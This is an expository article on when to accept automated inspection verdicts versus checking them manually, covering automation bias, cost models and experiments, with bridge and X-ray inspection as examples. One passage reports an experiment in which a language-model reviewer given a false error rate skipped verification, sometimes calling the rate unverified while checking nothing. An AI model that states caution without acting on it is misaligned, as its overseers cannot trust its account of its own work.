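# Fast automatic decisions and slower manual checks in safety-critical inspection

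## How people and machines share an inspection

Inspection means examining an object for defects and deciding what to do about any that turn up. Inspectors examine bridges, railway track, pipelines, aircraft parts and airport baggage, and a wrong verdict on any of these can kill people. For a long time, inspectors relied on their eyes, hands and simple instruments. Today, a camera or another sensor can often examine the same objects faster, with software giving the verdict. Whoever is responsible can then accept that verdict at once, take time to check it, or have a person do the whole inspection.

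*Development of UAS-enabled Bridge Deck Inspection System from Investigation to Implementation* (Almasi, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a set of tools for New Mexico's transportation department. A drone, or uncrewed aircraft system (UAS), photographs the bridge deck, the slab that carries the traffic. An inspector uploads the pictures to a web page, and the software returns each one with a half-transparent layer over the places where it has detected spalling (concrete that has flaked or broken away). Another tool marks cracks.

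Another tool rates the whole bridge deck. Its neural network has learned to reproduce small squares of undamaged concrete, so it reproduces damaged squares badly, and the size of the error indicates how abnormal a square is. The software converts these errors into a rating on the scale of the National Bridge Inventory, the federal register of bridges, where 9 is excellent. The rating matched the official one on six of seven test bridges, though a rule that called every deck "fair" would have matched four. On the remaining bridge, number 6456, the software gave a 4 (poor) and the official record a 5 (fair). Almasi and colleagues suggest that the software may have picked up deterioration that the manual inspection had not yet documented. That is possible, but stains or old patches could also produce large errors, and an inspector who receives the 4 has to decide how to respond to it.

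### The steps of an inspection

In *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design*, Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021) studied the inspection of aircraft engine parts and divided it into five tasks. The inspector sets up the equipment, presents the item by turning it the right way, searches it for flaws, decides, and responds by sending the item on. Deciding involves naming the flaw and judging the item against the quality standard. Cabour and colleagues count recording as part of the response. When software is used, it is better to treat recording as a sixth task, since the file exists whether or not anyone acts on it.

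Machines now help with nearly every step of an inspection. In New Mexico, a program plans the flight path, a drone carries the camera to the deck, neural networks search the images, and software stores the marked images and measurements. People still handle the response, such as ordering a repair. Other states are working on similar tools. The Bridge Engineering Center's *Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (2025), written for Iowa, describes software that finds and measures cracks and spalling in drone images. The California Department of Transportation (2026) is researching an augmented-reality tool to detect cracks and corrosion.

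The decision about the item has changed the most. A 2019 review, cited by Cabour and colleagues in 2021, found that automatic systems supported the search for flaws and that the more advanced ones also classified them, but that none helped decide what the flaws meant for the item. Automatic deck ratings are now an exception, because a rating is a judgment about the item.

Searching and deciding are also the steps at which people do worst. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual error rate of human inspectors at 20 to 30 percent, citing work from 1975. It reports that misses, where an inspector passes a real defect as sound, are much more common than false alarms, where an inspector reports a sound item as defective. For liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to make surface cracks visible, it cites a detection rate of only about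 50 percent. A person's verdict is therefore a poor standard for a study to score a machine against.

### Four working arrangements

In manual inspection, a person examines the item and reaches a verdict without first seeing one from a machine. See and colleagues note that this persists partly because automatic equipment may not repay its price on small production runs. They also cite the Pantex Plant, which assembles and dismantles US nuclear weapons, where people still looked over cables, components and tools before each use as of 2017.

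The New Mexico crack and spalling tools run first and allow for a manual check, in which a person examines the item and confirms or overturns the machine's decision. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* notes that factories have long used a second inspection to correct the errors of the first. How much the manual check can catch depends on whether the inspector looks at every photograph or only those with a coloured patch, and whether they visit the bridge or stay at the desk.

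A machine and a person can also inspect the same items independently, and someone compares their results afterwards. The test on seven bridges compared software ratings with official ones in roughly this way. This arrangement saves no human time, because the person still does a full inspection. It does give a second chance to catch each defect, but how much that helps depends on whether the two miss different defects, and both may miss something like a hairline crack in deep shadow.

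The last arrangement is automatic inspection alone. The machine measures or images the item and makes a decision, which stands unless someone overturns it. The person supervises the system and may make spot checks. See and colleagues warn that this job is harder than it looks, because attention tends to fade when people go from actively searching to passively watching.

Older comparisons favoured combining people and machines. In *Evaluation of best system performance* (2003), Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues argued that neither could achieve superior inspection performance alone. They also wrote that people still outperformed machines at most tasks of spotting blemishes, though this is little guide to how current machines perform. The practical difficulties of combining the two remain more relevant. *Theoretical issues in the design of visual inspection systems* (2004) listed as unsolved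 problems how to divide the work between person and machine in real time and how the person perceives the machine's performance.

The inspector, the employer or the regulator may choose how people and machines share an inspection, and later evidence concerns all three. An inspector chooses item by item, by accepting an overlay or going to look. An employer chooses by buying the software, writing the procedure and setting the pace. A regulator chooses by requiring that a person examine certain things at certain intervals. On US railways, for example, the federal regulator has a say in how far automatic measurement may replace people who look at the track. These choices constrain one another. The engine inspectors whom Cabour and colleagues studied worked under standard procedures and safety policies that they had not written. If an employer allows ten seconds per image and the inspector accepts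 a wrong verdict, the time limit is probably part of the explanation.

### Reliability when defects are rare

Reliability is the share of the machine's verdicts that are correct. Sellers and researchers like to give it as a single number, which can hide how many defects the machine misses. In an invented batch of 1,000 items, ten have a defect. The machine finds six of the ten and raises a false alarm on about 2 percent of the sound items. Its reliability is about 98 percent, although it misses four of the ten defective items.

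| | Machine reports a defect | Machine passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item has a defect | 6 | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Item is sound | 20 (false alarms) | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

The machine is right on 976 of 1,000 items, a reliability of 97.6 percent, but it misses 40 percent of the defects. Because only 10 of the items are defective, a machine that passed every item would reach 99 percent. If 200 of the items were defective and the first machine's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its reliability would drop to about 90 percent, even though it would still find the same share of defects. Misses and false alarms therefore need separate figures, reported with the defect rate.

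The same problem arises within a single photograph, where few pixels show cracks. Almasi and colleagues note that a network that labelled every pixel as background would still score high. When they trained a small network to label their pictures, they therefore penalised errors on crack pixels fifty times as heavily. The main crack network then classified 95 percent of pixels correctly. Its overlap with the reference cracks (the pixels that both mark, divided by the pixels that either marks) was 75 percent, which is the more informative figure. However, the test images came from the set that the small network had labelled, so even this score partly measures agreement between two networks.

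A better machine solves only part of the problem. Cabour and colleagues, citing a 2012 review, describe automatic systems that detect up to 98 percent of defects with about 2 percent false alarms. In the batch above, such a machine would find nearly all ten defects but still raise 20 false alarms, so two of every three reports would be wrong.

A manual check of only the 26 reported items in the table can clear the 20 false alarms, but it cannot catch the four missed defects, which are among the 974 items that nobody looks at again. Yet someone who accepts every "sound" verdict without checking will be right more than 99 times in 100, so day-to-day experience will give them little reason to change this habit.

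### Automation bias and sensible acceptance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe two errors that result from it. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, an inspector may miss a crack that is visible in a photograph because the software did not mark it. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong verdict when contrary evidence was available. For example, lines between sections of concrete can resemble cracks. An inspector makes a commission error if the software marks such a line as a crack and the inspector orders a repair without looking closely at the photograph.

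Romeo and Conti report from earlier work that people are more likely to trust a machine's output too much when it is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. This is good evidence that effort changes behaviour. It does not establish that participants accepted too many wrong suggestions, because leaving a few labels wrong to save work may be reasonable when the errors matter little.

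Accepting an unchecked verdict is an error only if the check would have been worth the time. If each check takes five minutes, checking all 974 passed items would take about 81 hours, and a checker who misses one defect in four would find three of the four defects among them. That would waste two working weeks if the defects were cosmetic flaws in a footpath, but it would be worthwhile if they were cracks in a girder that holds up a motorway. A fuller calculation would make this judgement exact by assigning values to the time and to each kind of error. Inspectors already seem to reason this way. Cabour and colleagues cite two studies which concluded that inspectors decide whether to keep looking based partly on how likely a defect is.

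A human check can make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who neglects correlation, treating the machine's verdict as fresh evidence although both have drawn on much of the same information. Under that assumption, there is always some level of machine capability beyond which the machine alone does better than either the person alone or the two together. The machine has to be better than the person by some margin if the overlap in information is moderate, but any advantage is enough if the overlap is severe. This result is theoretical and depends on the person making this particular mistake.

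Speed-driven automation bias is therefore narrower than fast acceptance. It means accepting more wrong verdicts because accepting is quicker or time is short, beyond what the time saved justifies given the harm of a missed error. Showing that people let more errors through under a deadline is not enough to establish this bias, because a deadline makes each minute more valuable and so justifies some extra acceptance. Researchers also need to know how valuable the time was and how much harm a missed error would have done.

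Checking a bridge manually takes the inspector's time, while a missed defect endangers the people who use the bridge. An inspector may weigh his or her own interests well and still check too little to protect the public. In that case, the remedy is to change the pay, the quota or the rules rather than to train inspectors against bias.

The opposite failure, which Romeo and Conti call disuse, is to distrust a machine and ignore it when it is right. False alarms make this more likely. An inspector who has followed up 26 reports and found 20 of them false may start to dismiss them all, including the six that identify real defects. Either error could occur with Bridge 6456. If its deck has deteriorated, keeping the official rating of 5 without another look is disuse. If it has not, lowering the rating to 4 based only on the software's output, against the official record, is a commission error.

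## Cost models of when a manual check is worth the time

In the earlier batch of 1,000 items, checking everything the machine had passed took about 81 hours and found three defects. Anyone who can estimate the cost of an hour of work, of missing a defect and of wrongly rejecting a sound item can work out whether such a check is worthwhile.

### A rule for items that the machine has passed

Suppose the machine has passed an item, and an inspector can either accept that result or spend a few minutes checking it. The best choice depends on seven quantities, whose values in the table are invented.

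| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of passed items that have a defect | 0.5% |
| d | Chance that the check finds a defect that is there | Depends on the length of the check |
| L | Cost of a miss | Varies |
| w | Value of one minute of the inspector's time | $1.50 |
| t | Minutes spent | 5, 10 or 40 |
| f | Chance that the check wrongly rejects a sound item | 2% |
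| F | Cost of wrongly rejecting a sound item | $200 |

If the inspector accepts the verdict, the expected cost is q·L, the chance of a defect multiplied by the cost of missing it. A check has three costs. The inspector's time costs w·t. The check overlooks a real defect with probability 1−d, so misses still cost q·(1−d)·L on average. Finally, a share 1−q of the items are sound, and the inspector wrongly rejects a share f of those, at an expected cost of (1−q)·f·F. Checking is cheaper when the three together come to less than q·L:

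w·t + (1−q)·f·F + q·(1−d)·L < q·L

Subtracting q·(1−d)·L from both sides gives the rule. Check the item if

q·d·L > w·t + (1−q)·f·F

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check. L is the cost of missing the defect minus the cost of repairing it today.

The share q is the defect rate among the items that the machine has passed, not among the whole batch, so it reflects how many defects the machine misses. In the earlier batch, 4 of the 974 passed items (0.4 percent) were defective. If 200 of the 1,000 items had been defective, the same machine would have passed 864 items, 80 of them (9 percent) defective.

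In the example, a 5-minute check finds 50 percent of the defects, a 10-minute check finds 70 percent, and a full 40-minute manual inspection finds 80 percent. For each, the expected cost of wrongly rejecting sound items is 0.995 × 0.02 × $200, or $3.98.

| Option | Time | Wrong rejections | Remaining misses | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $0 | $0 | 0.005·L | 0.005·L |
| 5-minute check | $7.50 | $3.98 | 0.0025·L | $11.48 + 0.0025·L |
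| 10-minute check | $15.00 | $3.98 | 0.0015·L | $18.98 + 0.0015·L |
| 40-minute inspection | $60.00 | $3.98 | 0.001·L | $63.98 + 0.001·L |

Accepting and the 5-minute check cost the same when 0.005·L equals $11.48 + 0.0025·L, which happens when L is $11.48 ÷ 0.0025, or about $4,590. Below that, accepting is cheapest. Extending the check from 5 minutes to 10 adds $7.50 and reduces the cost of misses by 0.001·L, so it saves money once L exceeds $7,500. Extending it from 10 minutes to 40 adds another $45 and reduces the cost of misses by 0.0005·L, so it saves money once L exceeds $90,000.

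Whether a manual check is worth the time can depend on how long it takes. If a miss costs $5,000, a 5-minute check costs $11.48 and prevents $12.50 of expected loss, while a 10-minute check costs $18.98 and prevents $17.50. If the written procedure allows only the longer check, accepting the automatic verdict has the lower expected cost.

Items that the machine has reported need a separate calculation. If the inspector rejects them by default, a check can cause a miss by clearing a real defect. In the earlier batch, 20 of the 26 reported items were sound. A 10-minute check that clears 98 percent of the sound items saves about $151 per reported item and costs $15 in time. It also overlooks 30 percent of the real defects, which adds an expected cost of 0.069·L per reported item. With these figures, the check is worth the time only if L is below about $1,960. The limit is higher if the machine's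 mark on the image shows the inspector where to look, because the check then overlooks fewer defects.

### Machine speed and the number of items

The rule does not include the machine's speed. If new software analyses an image in a second instead of a minute but makes the same mistakes, the same items are still worth checking manually.

As the machine gets faster, one person can check a smaller share of the items it passes. A person making 10-minute checks gets through six items an hour, which is 30 percent of the items if the machine passes 20 an hour, but only 3 percent if it passes 200. Checking all 200 would take 34 people.

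With so many items, the best length of check changes too. On average, one of the 200 items that arrive each hour has a defect. Six 10-minute checks on items picked at random find 0.021 defects an hour, or roughly one every 48 hours. Twelve 5-minute checks find 0.03 an hour, or one every 33 hours. If a miss costs $50,000, a 10-minute check is best for a single item considered alone, but a lone inspector with 200 items an hour prevents more loss with 5-minute checks. Time spent on one item is taken from others, so a minute of the inspector's time is worth well above the wage.

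Experiments are needed to test whether people under time pressure cut their checks by more than this justifies. Random picking is also the worst case, because if the software can rank the passed items by how doubtful they were, the inspector can spend the same hour on those with the highest q.

### How detection rises with time

The invented detection rates rise quickly and then level off, as real ones tend to. Drury's *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) describes seven studies in which speed affected accuracy in a similar way whatever the product. It also gives a method for finding the speed that minimizes the total cost of inspection. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) develops this into a calculation for several types of fault, covering both inspectors who set their own pace and those whose pace is set for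 them.

Detection levels off as inspection time increases because an inspector has to find a suspicious spot and then judge it, and more time helps much less with judging than with finding. A mark that looks like a harmless stain after ten seconds will probably still look like one after a minute.

In the simplest model of search, the eye moves about at random with no memory of where it has been. Each further second then offers the same chance of landing on a defect that the inspector has not yet found, and the chance of still not having found it shrinks exponentially. Adding a ceiling for defects that the inspector sees but misjudges gives

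d(t) = D·(1 − e^(−t/κ))

where D is the ceiling and κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find a defect that the inspector is capable of recognising. With D at 83 percent and κ at 5.5 minutes, the formula gives detection rates of about 50, 70 and 83 percent after 5, 10 and 40 minutes, close to those in the example.

In the mid-2000s, *Two-component model of security inspection* (Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger) fitted a curve of this kind to data from 416 airport screeners. Each screener judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. The curve accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in a typical screener's results. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers built each curve from the times when a screener chose to answer, and any such running total rises and then flattens. For security reasons, they also multiplied the detection rates by an undisclosed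 constant, so only the shape of the curves is meaningful.

The formula shows when to stop looking. A further minute is worthwhile as long as the loss it prevents exceeds w, which leads to a best checking time of

t = κ·ln(q·L·D ÷ (w·κ))

In the example, raising the cost of a miss from $50,000 to $500,000 increases the best inspection time only from about 18 minutes to about 30, because by then the inspector has already found most of the defects that looking can find.

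Changing the inspection time only moves an inspector along the curve, but other changes can raise the curve itself. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry*, which uses the inspection of aircraft structures as its example, argues that this is why some measures improve both quality and output. Training may be one such measure. The X-ray screeners who had completed a computer-based course took an average of 5.7 seconds to identify a bomb, compared with 9.1 seconds for those who had not, and they were also more accurate.

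### Sensitivity, decision criterion and shared misses

A detection rate alone doesn't show how readily an inspector rejects items. An inspector who rejected every item would find every defect. Signal detection theory measures this readiness separately from the ability to tell defective items from sound ones. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* notes that researchers apply the theory to people, machines and combinations of the two.

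Signal detection theory assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence for a defect. Defective items produce more on average, but the amounts for defective and sound items overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion is the amount of evidence at which the inspector rejects an item. Raising it increases misses and reduces false alarms without changing sensitivity.

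An inspector who finds 70 percent of defects and wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound items has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6. With the same sensitivity but a looser criterion, the inspector could find 90 percent of defects and wrongly reject 10 percent of sound items, without spending more time. In the cost example, where L is the cost of a miss, the extra detection saves about 0.001·L per item and the extra rejections cost about $16 per item. The looser criterion therefore saves money when a miss costs more than about $16,000.

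The same costs determine the best threshold for rejecting an item. Rejection is worthwhile if the evidence is at least (1−q)·F ÷ (q·L) times as likely to come from a defective item as from a sound one, where q is the share of items that are defective, F is the cost of rejecting a sound item and L is the cost of a miss. This threshold is about 5 if a miss costs $7,500 and 0.44 if it costs $90,000, so at the higher cost the inspector should reject even some items that look more like sound ones than defective ones.

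The X-ray screeners seemed to differ in their criteria. Among those without the special training, screeners who found more bombs also tended to raise more false alarms (correlation 0.67). In the trained group the correlation was slightly negative, so differences in skill probably mattered more there.

The inspector's detection rate, d, applies to defects that the machine has already missed, and those may be harder to find. The calculations so far use the same rate for every defect. Suppose 100 items have a defect, the machine misses 40 of them, and a person making 10-minute checks on all 100 would miss 30.

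| Defects that both miss | Found by the check among the machine's 40 misses | d | Cost of a miss above which the 10-minute check beats accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (misses unrelated) | 28 | 70% | about $5,400 |
| 24 | 16 | 40% | about $9,500 |
| 30 (complete overlap) | 10 | 25% | about $15,200 |

The inspector is equally good in all three rows, but a manual check adds less when there are more defects that both the machine and the inspector miss. To estimate d, an employer has to test inspectors on defects the machine missed, because a test on a general mix of defects will overstate the check's value.

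Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse a person working with an automatic monitor, treating the two as noisy and partly correlated sources of information. Designers usually set the machine's alarm criterion so that the machine performs as well as possible alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the pair, and that the best setting depends on the person's workload. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites another of their results, that the pair may outperform the person alone only when the machine raises relatively few false alarms.

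An invented example shows how this can happen. The earlier machine reported 26 items, six of them defective. At 10 minutes each, an inspector needs 260 minutes to check them and confirms about four of the six defects. Suppose the supplier loosens the machine's criterion so that it finds nine of the ten defects but also reports 10 percent of the sound items. The inspector then has 108 reports to check in the same 260 minutes, or 2.4 minutes each. On the search curve above, that is enough to confirm about 30 percent of the defects, so the inspector confirms fewer than three of the nine, compared with about four when the machine found only six.

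### When the machine is not worth using

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine before either has inspected anything. The employer chooses the one with the higher expected value, which depends on how likely each is to miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions.

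If 1 percent of items are defective, a machine misses 40 percent of defects and a manual inspection misses 20 percent, the expected cost of misses per item is 0.004·L for the machine and 0.002·L for the manual inspection, where L is the cost of one miss. With equal false-alarm rates, manual inspection therefore has the lower error cost at any L. But if each inspection takes 40 minutes of work costing $60, it is worth doing only when a miss costs more than $30,000.

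People also leave automation unused, and Kirlik (1993) argued that this may be the right choice. An earlier version of the argument, *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991), describes the experiment that prompted it. Five people each flew a simulated helicopter while typing commands to four others. The autopilot flew at no more than 75 percent of the top manual speed and used more fuel, so its designers expected pilots to switch it on before typing and to fly by hand the rest of the time. None of the pilots did this. Two used the autopilot almost constantly, one hardly ever used it, and the other two switched it on and off at times that didn't match their typing.

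Switching the autopilot on took about 8 seconds, and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Kirlik used a Markov decision process, a model that finds the best action in each state of a changing system, to work out when switching was worthwhile. In a rough version of the calculation, a pilot flies by hand for 40 seconds and then types for 10. Flying by hand yields 1.4 units a second, the autopilot yields 1, and leaving the helicopter unattended yields nothing. Without the autopilot, the total is 56 units in 50 seconds, or 1.12 a second. Using the autopilot during typing raises the total to 66 units, but the pilot loses one second switching it off and some time switching it on. If switching on takes 1 second, the result is 66 units in 52 seconds, or 1.27 a second. If it takes 8 seconds, the result is 66 units in 59 seconds, or 1.12 a second, which is no better than going without the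 autopilot.

In Kirlik's full model, a pilot of this skill should stop switching once the set-up time exceeds about 7 seconds. When the penalty for delaying typing is high, switching is worthwhile only if set-up takes a second or less. Kirlik could not measure that penalty precisely, and the model does not establish why the five pilots acted as they did, but it does show that avoiding an aid can be sensible even when the aid works well. An inspector's comparison should include the minutes spent opening the software, loading the photographs and finding the right one.

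When a check happens within a longer process also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out computer tasks in many steps. Forty-eight people finished their tasks 13.54 percent faster on average when the agent paused for checks at points chosen by a cost model than when they could check only at the end. Checking only at the end lets an early error spoil the later steps. A drone survey may work similarly, since someone who looks through the photographs before the drone leaves the bridge can easily have it fly again. The experiment measured time, so it offers little evidence on misses.

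### Trusting the machine too much

Often nobody knows what a miss costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests dividing the time saved per task by skipping the manual check by the extra errors per task that result. If a miss costs more time than that, the manual check is worth doing.

Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, on a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants given the model and an overview of how to use it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without the model, but were 24.5 percentage points more likely to be wrong. Using the model was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer was less harmful than losing about 47 minutes of work.

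Lijo also models how long a person should spend checking AI-written drafts, using the exponential search curve without a ceiling and measuring all losses in minutes. In the main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it leads to a loss of 600. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)). Above that threshold, the best checking time in minutes is 5·ln(q ÷ 0.85%), where q is the percentage of drafts with an error. This is about 4 minutes when q is 2 percent and 12 minutes when q is 10 percent.

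In both cases, 0.85 percent of the drafts still go out with an error. When the machine is more reliable, the person spends less time checking, and the shorter check misses enough additional errors to cancel the whole gain in accuracy. The error rate starts to fall only when the machine is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time.

*An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) reports a similar pattern in factory inspectors, who detected a smaller share of faults when fewer came in. Its analysis indicated that they were trying to keep the percentage of faulty goods going out constant. So d may fall when q falls, which would make checks on a very reliable machine less useful than the rule suggests. Faster feedback on their performance halved the percentage of faults the inspectors missed.

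Lijo's result depends on the assumption that a long enough search would find every error. If some defects stay invisible however long the inspector looks, they get through in proportion to q, and a more reliable machine does reduce misses. Inspection of bridges and engine parts is probably closer to this second case.

The model also estimates how much time is lost when a person misjudges the error rate. If they believe errors are ten times rarer than they are, but still do some checking, they spend about 12 minutes less on each task but lose about 33 minutes overall once the later damage is included. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, because unnecessary checking takes little time compared with the ten hours lost to each missed error.

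Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on AI models, with no human participants. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It received short financial briefs containing nine figures, some with one figure deliberately wrong, and could look up the correct values in company filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore came to 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs contained an error.

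In the main test, 30 percent of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewing model that the rate was 3 percent. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When Lijo gave the true rate, every review included some checking and no errors got through. In another 40 reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified. In 26 of those, the model described the rate as unverified but checked nothing.

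Given the rate of 3 percent, skipping the check was correct, because it risked an expected loss of 18 minutes to save 27. The estimate of q was wrong. The results are therefore not an example of speed-driven automation bias, even though the work was faster and worse. They come from one model that followed costs written into its instructions, and Lijo cautions that they are not direct evidence about people.

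### Unknown error rates, catastrophes and costs to others

Inspectors face the same difficulty whenever they rely on a supplier's claim about reliability, and estimating q well takes many checks. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of passed items are defective, the method Lijo uses requires about 600 consecutive checks that find no defects. This assumes that the checks would find any defect. If they find only 70 percent of defects, the number rises to about 855, or more than 140 hours at 10 minutes per check. The result applies only to the same machine and the same kind of item, and a software update or a change in the weather can make it out of date.

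When a miss could be catastrophic, it is not feasible to collect enough data to determine whether a manual check is worth the time. Suppose a missed defect could cause a collapse costing $1 billion. A 10-minute check is worthwhile unless fewer than about one in 37 million passed items has such a defect, and confirming a rate that low would take more than 100 million checks that find no such defect. In practice, engineers have to decide by judging how the structure could fail. Longer checks may not help much, because the detection rate levels off. A method that looks for different signs, such as ultrasound, can help more than another half hour of visual inspection.

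Under expected value, a one-in-a-million chance of that collapse also counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000. Many people would reject this comparison because the collapse could kill hundreds. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other decision criteria for this kind of choice. One possibility is a fixed limit on risk. If a regulator allowed at most one item in 1,000 to enter service with a defect, and q was 0.5 percent, the check would have to find at least 80 percent of defects. Of the options in the example, only the 40-minute inspection finds that many, whatever the inspector's time is worth.

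Finally, the rule's result depends on whose losses it counts. An inspector who would pay $2,000 to avoid the reprimand they expect for a miss should accept every verdict in the example, even if the public stands to lose $100,000. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI system and either check the result or not. The institution that employs the worker typically has more to lose from a failure and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort.

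In an illustrative setting, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI system 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. If the worker checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile, handing over the task unchecked lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units for the worker and 2.6 for the institution. The worker still gains whenever doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The institution recovers only 30 percent of the effort saved. Since manual work takes at most 5 units, the institution recovers at most 1.5 and always ends up worse off.

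The worker in this model has no bias and knows exactly how reliable the AI system is. Behaviour still changes abruptly, as a worker who needs 1.3 units of effort for the task does all of it by hand, while one who needs 1.5 units delegates all of it to the AI. A better AI system can leave the institution worse off. If its success rate rose to 70 percent, a worker who needs 1 unit would switch from doing the task by hand to delegating it, and the institution would lose 1.3 units to recover 0.3. The abruptness comes partly from the mathematics, and it softens when Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with reliance on AI. Having limited time or overestimating the AI system pushes the worker further towards accepting its output unchecked.

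Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate such quantities from data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7 percent of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5 percent with the AI system's output. The average time fell from about 173 to 117 seconds. By Lijo's measure, using the output was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong reading was worth less than about 18 minutes. The drop in accuracy amounts to two cases and could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of their model.

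An employer that can observe checking can pay workers for it directly. In the model, this payment makes more workers check and shrinks the range in which AI leaves the institution worse off. But the employer has to be able to tell a real check from a click on "confirm", and how well the payment works depends on how good a worker is at finding errors.

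## Experiments on when people choose the machine or do it themselves

The cost rule shows when a manual check is worth the time, but only experiments can show whether people follow it. In some of the experiments described here, participants could use a machine's answer, check it or do the task themselves. In others, the researchers varied the cost of a check or a mistake. None of the effects they found depends on a deadline. Few, if any, of the participants were professional inspectors, and most had very little to gain or lose.

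### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992), working with Neville Moray, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. The operators decided when to use the controllers and when to control the plant by hand. Over four experiments, Lee introduced faults and collected ratings of the operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

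The two ratings together corresponded closely to the operators' choices. A statistical model that combined them with each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three controllers, which is high for a model of behaviour. The ratings alone may explain less, because a time-series model like this one predicts later values partly from earlier ones and can therefore easily predict someone who stays on manual control out of habit. The same model described the operators' choices in a further experiment with different faults.

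A fault affected trust for several trials, so an operator may keep working by hand for a while after a controller has recovered. In terms of the cost rule, that operator is using an outdated estimate of how often the machine is wrong. Operators also looked more often at the controllers they distrusted. This makes sense, but it means they watch a trusted controller less closely when it fails.

Later research fits this pattern. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes two earlier experiments. In one, the difference between people's trust in the machine and their self-confidence strongly predicted whether they or the machine took control, and people were generally biased towards their own abilities. In the other, people tended to disregard automated advice when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, particularly in familiar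 settings, which would include a bridge that an inspector has examined for twenty years.

People may hand work over to a machine more readily when they can take it back. In a 1998 experiment on tracking targets, participants used an automatic tracker more than earlier research would have suggested, possibly because they could still handle any target the tracker failed to follow. However, when the tracker was reliable, some participants failed to recognise its errors even with feedback.

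### Preferring one's own judgement

People sometimes do a task themselves even when a machine would do it better. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2007), in a study of target detection, distinguished two errors that can lead to this. An appraisal error is misjudging whether the person or the machine performs better. An intent error is not using the machine despite knowing that it is more likely to be right. Cornelius (2025), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, studied intent errors using simulated firing decisions in which some participants could rely on advice from an error-free machine. If a participant knows that the advice is never wrong, rejecting it can't be an appraisal error.

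Showing people figures on the machine's performance may correct an appraisal error, but it will do little for someone who already accepts the figures and still wants to make the decision themselves.

In a 1999 experiment, 67 percent of the college students chose to ignore an automated aid. They had already done the work of making their own decisions before they saw the aid's, so saving effort can't explain why they kept their own answers.

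More recent evidence also suggests that people use diagnostic aids too little. In 2023, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues tested 127 people on a signal detection task, with and without a diagnostic aid (*Leaving money on the table*, 2025). Task difficulty and the aid's reliability varied between groups. The researchers compared each group's accuracy with that of the best possible strategy for using the aid. Participants always fell short, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

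This can happen even if people trust better machines no less, because someone who follows every aid equally often falls further short of the aid's accuracy when the aid is better. Suppose a person who is right 70 percent of the time follows an aid on a random half of the items. If the aid is right 75 percent of the time, the person gets 72.5 percent right, which is 2.5 points less than by always following it. If the aid is right 95 percent of the time, the person gets 82.5 percent right, which is 12.5 points less.

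Underestimating the machine is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse task in which an aid was right 75 percent of the time for everyone, but the researchers gave different groups different figures. Participants told 60 percent or the correct 75 percent underestimated the aid, while those told 90 percent estimated its accuracy more closely. Exaggerating a machine's reliability would be a poor way to correct this, since some buyers will believe the exaggeration.

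### What a check costs and what an error costs

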